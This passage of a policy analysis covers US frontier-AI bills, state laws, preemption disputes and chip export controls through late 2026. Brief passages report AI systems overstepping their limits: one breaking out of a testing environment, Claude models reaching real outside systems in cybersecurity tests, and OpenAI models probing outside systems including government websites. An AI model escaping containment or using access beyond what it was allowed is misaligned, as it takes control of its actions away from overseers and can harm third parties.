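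| Revised FRONTIER Act, Trahan (November 2026) | Frontier developers | Accept independent evaluation | Block a dangerous model | Published |
| SAFE AI Act, Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy (November 2026) | Frontier developers | Meet government standards and admit government testers | Block a release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act, Schiff (December 2026) | Developers of advanced models | Get approval before release | Refuse approval | Introduced |

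Only the 2023 Thune and Klobuchar bill won a committee vote and then stalled, as AICOA and the privacy bills did. The others got no further than the point where a committee chair decides whether to hold a markup, though some are only weeks or months old.

### Licences, self-certification and tests

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework was the earliest proposal and one of the strictest. A company building a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 would have needed a licence from a new independent body. To keep the licence, it would have had to test its models before release and report harmful incidents. People harmed by its AI could have sued. The framework was a one-page outline, and the two senators never turned it into a bill.

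Thune and Klobuchar's bill got further but would have imposed much less on frontier developers, because it regulated uses of AI, not the training of powerful models. For example, an electricity company that wanted AI to run part of the grid would have had to assess the risks a month beforehand and certify that the system met the Commerce Department's testing standards. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but neither it nor the committee's other AI bills got a floor vote.

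S. 5616 of the 118th Congress came closer to the 2023 framework. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models and the chips and cloud computing used to train them. Mitt Romney, a retiring Utah Republican, introduced it with four colleagues about two weeks before that Congress ended, too late for it to advance.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the AI Risk Evaluation Act. The Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, would test advanced models for dangers such as loss of human control, and there would be no licensing body. A developer that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. In the programme's first year, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years.

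Under the bill, a developer that took part in the tests could still release a model that did badly in them, so it is weaker than the same senators' framework of two years earlier. Hawley described the bill modestly in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), saying the administration already did some of this testing informally and he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

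### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The bill with the most detailed public history is the Great American AI Act, which House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft in June 2026. The draft is 269 pages long (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Two more members from each party supported it, but the House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours.

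Much of the draft concerned matters other than frontier AI, such as job statistics, research grants and cybersecurity. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary*, the frontier provisions would require a developer with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. The developer would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger.

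The developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private firm licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The firm would check whether the developer's plan was good enough and whether the developer followed it. Rep. Lori Trahan's office defended the use of private firms in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), arguing that they can adapt faster than a federal regulator.

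The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and this drew much of the opposition. The sponsors spent seven weeks on revisions and kept only the frontier provisions, which became the FRONTIER Act. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), they introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, with three sponsors from each party. The Speaker referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, and LegiScan showed no further action as of September.

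The July bill, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes it, changed which developers each requirement would cover. Under the June draft, a hypothetical developer with $600 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would have needed a verifier to judge whether its safety plan was adequate. Under the July bill, it would need only an annual audit of whether it follows the plan, because the verifier requirement now starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Under the June draft, a start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would have had to publish a report with each new model and disclose serious incidents. The July bill would also require it to have a full safety plan and an audit.

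The sponsors also dropped protection for whistleblowers. Under the June draft, employees punished by their company for reporting a violation would have got their jobs back and double back pay. ARI, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, criticised the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

The sponsors weakened the bill in these two respects, but they also added its strongest power, an emergency order. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The model might do so by helping someone build a weapon, by committing a serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control.

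Suppose a verifier with access to a large developer's records concludes that the developer's newest model could soon help someone release a pathogen. The verifier has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model under a provisional order. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new written finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. The penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million.

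The same section makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit a president who wanted to act faster or with less evidence.

The bill's weak point is that verifiers would accept a developer's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could claim benefits large enough to excuse almost any risk, and a firm hired by the company would judge the claim. The bill would reduce this problem, but not remove it, by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for safety plans and the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* notes that verifiers would also have broad immunity from lawsuits,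 which removes one reason for them to be strict.

On balance, the July bill is stronger than the June draft and narrower on state law. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new version (Capitol Releases). Some of the sponsors were responding to events as well as lobbying. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

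### A duty of care in the Senate

By September the Senate had its own draft, which Thune was working on with Klobuchar and Cruz. Thune's aides said it built on the 2023 bill, but it sounds much stricter. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report whose sources included two Senate aides. Under the reported draft, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

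The negotiators published no text. They had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz had scheduled a committee markup before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

KOSA's duty of care helped stop the bill in the House because regulators would have had to judge speech. That objection mostly disappears when the harm is a biological weapon, but the objection to official discretion remains, since a senator might trust one president's appointee to decide which models are unsafe and distrust the next one's.

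The draft had unusually powerful backing, since one senator who wrote it controlled the Senate schedule and another chaired the relevant committee. The committee still had not marked it up by mid-September, and both men lose those posts in January. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and its likely next chair, did not take part in the talks. She told the Senate that federal law needed independent testing and strong standards, and she opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

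### September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic afterward disclosed a fourth case of a Claude model reaching real outside systems during a cybersecurity test, and its chief executive called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had probed outside systems, including US and Australian government websites, and on September 25 it paused training of its most capable models.

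On September 15, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the AI Risk Evaluation Act, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted the bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, which would require a human-operated kill switch in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The Senate had no vote planned on the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley bills, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

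Republican leaders gave them little help. On September 14 President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that the companies could "self-police" and that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. He had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election.

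Thune was more open, calling his work with Klobuchar the "right approach", but he wasn't sure it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, saw nothing ready for a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day.

On September 16, John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had turned against AICOA, asked the Senate to pass a kill switch bill by unanimous consent. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls it the AI Emergency Button Act. AI companies, not the government, would control the switch. Kennedy had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the weeks after them.

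Rand Paul objected. He said the next day that regulating something so widespread required industry testimony and a debate over how to do it, and that doing it in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy" (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). His objection to the process was reasonable, since Kennedy had only just brought the bill forward. But Congress had held hearings on AI since 2023, and Paul offered no alternative bill.

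Kennedy's bill was also modest, because a switch can stop a model running on its developer's own servers but not stolen or downloaded copies. The Lieu and Moran bill has the same limit, although it would let an official order a shutdown against the company's wishes.

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, tried next. On September 29 he asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, but Cruz objected (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz was still negotiating his own bill, which may have been enough reason for him to block a rival one. Warner promised to keep pushing for his bill. On the same day, AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump at the White House.

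Neither objection is strong evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bills, and a sponsor who expects an objection may make the request anyway for the publicity. Kennedy's explanation is better evidence, because he had every reason to claim support but said there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything on AI.

### Stricter bills, fewer Republicans

After the midterms, the proposals became stricter. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act to leave stronger state laws in place. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill still relies on a Commerce Department office and private evaluators. It would let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

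On November 19, Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Maloy welcomed outside checks on the companies' work and said the bill "leaves room for Utah" to write its own safeguards. A discussion draft followed in early December.

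Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills, and the draft supports that judgment. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

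The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of the work. CAISI could therefore stop a company from handing all its AI research to AI systems, which many researchers fear would speed up progress beyond human control. No earlier bill addressed this directly.

Most of these duties would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in December 2027, they would apply from June 2029. The emergency powers would take effect almost at once, so until the other duties began, the government could halt a dangerous model but would have few ways to find one.

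The third current bill, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before any advanced model is released. This in effect returns to the licensing idea of 2023.

Since June, the sponsors of frontier bills have mostly strengthened their texts, while the sponsors of the 2024 privacy bill weakened theirs. The series of incidents is surely one reason. Another is that no committee has marked up a frontier bill, so the sponsors haven't yet had to count votes. Sponsors usually weaken a bill when they are a few votes short.

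Stricter texts may lose Republican sponsors. Three Republicans backed the FRONTIER Act in July, but of the three current bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. A committee controlled by Democrats could approve any of the three without Republican votes, but the Senate couldn't pass it without them. All the pending bills will almost certainly die on January 3, and their sponsors will have to decide which version to bring back.

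### Chip controls and the defence bill

Limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad have had a better route through Congress than other AI controls, because they fit easily into the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. They restrict chipmakers, above all Nvidia, and aim to slow China's progress, but they would not make American models safer.

The best test so far is the GAIN AI Act, sponsored in the Senate by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would have required companies seeking a licence to export advanced chips to countries such as China to certify that American buyers had priority. In October 2025 the Senate included it in its version of the fiscal year 2026 defence bill. Nvidia lobbied against it and the White House opposed it, while Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of chips, supported it. House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final bill that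 December.

The same defence bill, which Trump signed, did restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, drawing on much of the FIGHT China Act by Representative Andy Barr and Senator John Cornyn. Being attached to a must-pass bill therefore helped one control on technology for China but didn't save another that the president and the most valuable chipmaker opposed.

In August 2026, Steptoe's tracker still listed the GAIN AI Act and the RESTRICT Act, a stricter proposal from New York Democrat Gregory Meeks, as only introduced. The RESTRICT Act would ban sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern, except to approved American customers there. The tracker also listed the FIGHT China Act as only introduced, even though most of it was already law, so a bill's own record can badly understate its progress.

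Nvidia's position in Congress has since weakened. In early December members of both parties questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over chips that had reached China through Megaspeed, and Hashim and colleagues expect subpoenas. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, on December 17. That is very late to influence this year's defence bill, which negotiators had not finished in mid-November. If they leave chip controls out, supporters can try again in the 2027 bill. Democrats will then run both armed services committees but will still need Trump's signature.

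## Why do federal AI bills break down over state law?

States have no authority over exports, so the chip bills never raised the question of preemption. Bills on frontier AI developers can't avoid it, because California, New York and Illinois already have laws on the same subject. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan began has had three versions since June 2026, and each treats state law differently.

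### What each side would give up

AI developers would like one national rule, and some would accept binding federal duties in return. How much they would accept depends on which rules stay in force if no bill passes (the status quo outcome). The table uses invented figures for a developer that would spend $10 million a year complying with a federal law.

| What the states have done | Cost with no federal law | Cost with a federal ceiling | Cost with a federal floor |
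|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Passed a few mild, similar laws | $5 million | $10 million | $11 million |
| Passed many strict, differing laws | $25 million | $10 million | $30 million |

In the first two cases, the developer does best if the bill stalls. In the third, a federal ceiling would save it $15 million a year. As with privacy law, a federal floor never saves it money.

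The frontier laws already enacted are closest to the second case, so developers want preemption mostly because they fear the third. Advocates of strict rules also expect the third case but welcome it, so the state laws that developers most want to prevent are the ones safety advocates least want to give up. A deal that both sides prefer to a stall therefore has to include something the states can't provide.

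*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives outside audits as an example of what federal law could add to state law. Illinois requires large developers to hire auditors, but the developers pay them, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for the audits. Auditors could end up competing to be the most lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licences of those that are too lenient.

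Developers could also gain protection from sudden federal decisions. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export control powers to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Anthropic had no hearing first. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer in that position the right to one.

### The ten-year ban

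In May 2025 House Republicans tried to get preemption without offering federal rules in return. They put a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill, which could pass the Senate by simple majority under budget reconciliation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, states could not have enforced laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, though they could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for it, later said she hadn't known it included the moratorium.

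In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, because reconciliation bills may contain only provisions that affect the budget. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Seventeen Republican governors were among the opponents.

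Cruz needed the support of Marsha Blackburn, whose state, Tennessee, protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 the two agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of people's likenesses. But the exemption would not have covered a law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a company could make that claim about almost any law it opposed. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day.

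Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The count exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted with the 99. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, the moratorium was lost, and its supporters had little reason to vote for it. But Republican leaders, with 53 senators, still couldn't assemble the 50 votes they needed.

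Blackburn said Congress could not block the states until it had passed laws such as KOSA and an online privacy framework. Both had stalled, so Congress's failure to regulate technology had become a reason not to let it stop the states from doing so. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads ARI, made the same argument against the Great American AI Act a year later. He told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled, and called preemption a "generational mistake".

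This is a very strong argument against a moratorium that replaces state laws with nothing. It is weaker against a bill that contains real rules, since passing one would mean that Congress had acted. Congress may still not update those rules, however. It passed the main federal law on children's online privacy in 1998 and has not revised it since, though the Federal Trade Commission has changed the regulations under it. This worry therefore matters less if the bill lets an agency tighten the rules without another act of Congress.

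### Preemption by order

In November 2025 President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI, and House leaders tried to attach a block on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which is considered must-pass. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported that they gave up in early December. The GAIN AI Act also failed to become law through the defence bill.

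Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some of the money left over from a federal broadband programme, and directed several agencies to look for their own ways to displace state rules. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

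Some people who want preemption largely agree with Butler about the limits of an order. Jung (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that only Congress can override state laws broadly. Lawsuits deal with one law at a time, and the government has to prove each law unconstitutional. By late June, Jung found, only the Justice Department had met the order's March deadline. The Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous laws, and the Federal Trade Commission had not issued its policy statement. In July the commission asked for comments on a draft in which it argued that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

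The order had one success. In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, and Colorado agreed the same day to pause enforcement. In May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a lighter one based on notices. EPIC complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

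Pressure against state AI regulation failed elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in committee and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it.

The order is best understood as an attempt to change what happens if Congress passes no bill, without making concessions. If the task force won enough cases, developers would again lose nothing from a stalled bill and would have little reason to accept audits. Opponents of the order were protecting their bargaining position in Congress as well as particular state laws.

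On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state AI laws it considered burdensome. It later offered more in return. According to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, the trade it proposed in June included KOSA, a federal age-verification rule and the NO FAKES Act, which protects people from unauthorised digital copies of their voice and likeness. Blackburn sponsors both KOSA and NO FAKES, so the White House was offering concessions to the groups whose objections had defeated the 2025 compromise. In March Blackburn had also released a draft AI bill that would override conflicting state laws, which suggests that in 2025 she objected to the terms rather than to preemption itself.

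But the June offer would compensate for AI preemption with laws on other subjects. Parents and musicians would gain, while people worried about catastrophic risk would lose the state laws they had and get nothing in return.

### What the states passed

| State bill | Duty to be able to shut models down | Outside audits | Whistleblower protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yes | Required | Yes | Vetoed, September 2024 |
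| California SB 53 | No | Optional | Yes | Signed, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Optional | No | Signed, December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Required | Yes | Passed, 2026 |

SB 1047 was the most ambitious of these bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, says it went much further than the European Union's AI Act. The bill covered companies that rent out computing power as well as AI developers, and required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be as dangerous.

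Newsom's stated reason was an argument for a broader law. But the bill he signed a year later, SB 53, was much lighter and still applied only to very large models. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), a policy group. In July 2025 the legislature added a requirement to hire outside evaluators, but it removed this before the final vote, so developers only have to disclose whether they used one.

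New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with amendments that brought it close to California's law. The original required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but the final text does neither. The sponsors also dropped a provision aimed at cheaper models distilled from larger ones, which they had probably added because of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

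Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which makes large frontier developers hire independent auditors. It allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California. California has since returned to outside evaluators in laws it passed in September 2026. So a provision that legislators drop one year can come back the next, sometimes in another state.

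The duties left in the state laws are modest. Most large developers already published plans similar to those the laws require, and Bullock points out that xAI satisfies California's law with a short document written in general terms. State legislatures diluted their AI bills under much the same company pressure that Congress faces.

Even so, the states passed their bills and Congress didn't. Democrats held both chambers and the governorship in all three states, and no bill needed a supermajority like the US Senate's 60 votes. The sponsors could settle with one governor, and they had no preemption clause to argue about because a state can't override its neighbours' laws. State laws are also easier to revise. A company or advocate that loses in Sacramento can try again next year, which lowers the stakes of any single bill. A federal ceiling might bind everyone for a decade, so each side has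 more reason to hold out for better terms.

CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about 12 percent, became law, compared with roughly 1 percent of bills in the current Congress. This comparison makes states look more productive than they are, since the 131 laws came from dozens of legislatures and few concerned frontier models. Most states have no frontier AI law. But a developer in California can't avoid California's law, so a few willing states are enough to change what the whole industry faces if Congress passes nothing.

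### Four ways to write the clause

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025), for ten and later five years | Most laws that regulate AI | None |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026), for three years | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), with no end date | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |
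| Revised FRONTIER Act (November 2026) | Laws that protect the public less than the federal act | Similar duties, plus a power to block dangerous models |

The June draft would freeze state laws on how companies develop AI models but not laws on how people use them. Its defenders could fairly say it was much narrower than the moratorium. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and override a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data.

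Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft would override far more than that. No earlier preemption law used the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have to guess what it meant. In similar cases, they have considered a state law's effects as well as its wording. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may regulate. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law's wording concerns the chatbot's use, but if a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might treat the law as a rule about development and strike it down.

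Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI but concluded that it would do more harm than good. Its main harm would be blocking laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when AI's dangers should be harder to deny. Because federal laws are much harder to pass than state ones, a framework that was good enough for 2026 could remain in place long after it became inadequate.

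The draft's three-year limit partly addresses this. After three years states could legislate again, and developers who wanted the freeze extended would have to go back to Congress and offer something in return. But Bullock thinks AI could have grave consequences for national security within two years, in which case the freeze would cover the years that matter most.

Bullock's argument also has some tension. If state governments are too weak to supervise frontier developers, as he says of Illinois, giving up their future laws should matter less. The best answer is that some useful laws need little administration. A state can make developers liable for harm, or protect employees who report dangers, without employing AI experts. Bullock would accept a federal law that replaced state rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports with stronger federal rules on the same subjects. He thought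 most of the AI safety community would at least stop opposing such a law.

Supporters of a broad override argue that a patchwork of state laws is costly. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and the FRONTIER Act would leave most of them alone, so even a correct figure would be a poor guide to that bill's effect on the budget.

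For frontier models, the patchwork of state laws is currently small. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. Audits provide a stronger argument for a single federal system. If ten states each required developers to give auditors access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, spies would have more places to steal them from. A single system would reduce that risk.

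### The July override

In July the sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption clause to match the duties in the rest of the bill. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would protect state laws on minors, on the government's own purchases and on companies that only use AI, and it would let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported both versions, called the result preferable to a fifty-state patchwork. According to Capitol Releases, the narrower clause also won over Public Knowledge.

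The July clause is close to the exchange Bullock had asked for, but unlike the June freeze, it never expires. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the sponsors aimed the clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing state laws.

The clause on incident reporting also overrides state rules on incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty to report applies only to developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. On a plain reading, a state could not require a smaller developer to report the theft of its model, and federal law would not require it either. Newsom warned about this gap in his veto of SB 1047.

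In other respects the clause leaves states more room than its critics might expect. States could not require a licence before release, because the bill counts official approval as part of auditing. But a state could probably still require that a model can be shut down, because that is not disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, unless a court found that the requirement conflicted with the federal scheme. The clause would therefore block the mild duties states have passed but probably not this stricter one, which they have so far rejected.

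### A federal floor

On November 19 Trahan released a summary that changed the clause to a minimum standard, so more protective state laws would remain in force. This answers Carson's objection, because states could still act even if Congress stalled for another decade.

If a federal act preserves state laws that are more protective, someone has to decide which laws qualify. Suppose the federal act requires reports of many kinds of incidents within 15 days, while a state requires reports of only a few kinds within 24 hours. The state law is stricter about speed but looser about scope. A court could compare the laws provision by provision or as a whole, and the two methods might give different answers. Developers would probably have to comply with both laws until a judge ruled.

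The larger problem is political. Developers would accept a federal law mainly to escape stricter state laws, and a floor leaves those laws in place. Having to comply with both is their most expensive outcome in the invented figures above. Trahan can still offer them limits on sudden federal orders, and perhaps some relief if state legislatures decide Washington has dealt with the matter. That is much less than a ceiling would give them, which may be why Obernolte, who had long wanted preemption, is not yet a sponsor.

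A federal floor, which lets states pass stricter laws, can still attract Republican votes. The KIDS Act did so in the House, but it required little of most platforms. Trahan's revision would require much more of developers, and its supporters would have to win Republican votes without the developers' help.

Sponsors could also combine the two approaches by setting a federal ceiling on reporting forms and auditor licences, with an expiry date, and a floor on everything else. Advocates gain little from fifty different versions of these forms and licences, developers dislike the differences, and security officials have reason to dislike them too. The July clause would come close to this if Congress closed its gap for smaller developers and added an end date.

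## Does frontier AI differ from earlier tech issues in ways that matter?

Preemption divides supporters of AI bills much as it divided supporters of the privacy bills. People who expect AI bills to do better usually argue that, unlike with the earlier bills, voters are alarmed, failures make the news, and some of the companies involved are asking for limits. Each of these differences will help only if it removes an obstacle that stalled the earlier bills, such as supporters who couldn't agree on a text, companies united in opposition, or leaders who wouldn't schedule a vote.

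### What the voters were angry about

Americans turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, in about a year. Brookings (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which the public was evenly split. Opposition reached 49 percent in a poll in early 2026 and 61 percent by the summer, according to PBS News. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November, most of them bans or restrictions. Opponents of data centres won all but two.

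The exit polls are harder to interpret. Hendrix (2026), in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*, reports that 56 percent of voters told NBC that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. *Reason* describes the same answers as being about AI data centres only, in which case they are weak evidence of attitudes to AI models. An NBC poll in October found that 3 percent of voters considered data centres the country's most important issue. Democrats whose ads featured data centres tended to do worse than those whose ads didn't, though *Reason* suggests this was because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too.

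Voters' main fear about data centres is higher electricity bills. Residents also complain about noise, water use and property values. These concerns have little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and states and towns can deal with most of them themselves. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia campaigned against data centres. In September, California passed seven laws on data centres' energy and water use.

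Many people also worry about losing jobs to AI. In an Ipsos survey in January, 72 percent wanted the government to act against these losses, up from 43 percent in April 2023, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*.

The best evidence of concern about the technology itself is a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In it, 73 percent worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent said slowing AI development would be good. Respondents could have taken "serious harm to society" to mean an engineered pandemic, mass unemployment or a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm. Jon Ossoff mentioned human extinction in a victory speech in Georgia, but the poll can't show how many voters had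 that in mind.

This attention gives party leaders a reason to schedule votes on AI that they never had for the privacy bills. But a senator can satisfy most of these voters with a bill on electricity rates or children's chatbots that does not regulate frontier developers. KOSA also had plenty of public support but died in the House.

Combining frontier rules with limits on data centres would attract more attention but lose votes. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress on AI policy, from 1 for sceptics to 5 for boosters. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

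### When a disaster produces a law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) explains how some disasters change what governments work on. It describes "focusing events", which are sudden and fairly rare, and which do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of it at about the same time as officials, so those who benefit from existing policy can't keep the problem quiet. The attention is more likely to produce a law if an organised group has a proposal ready.

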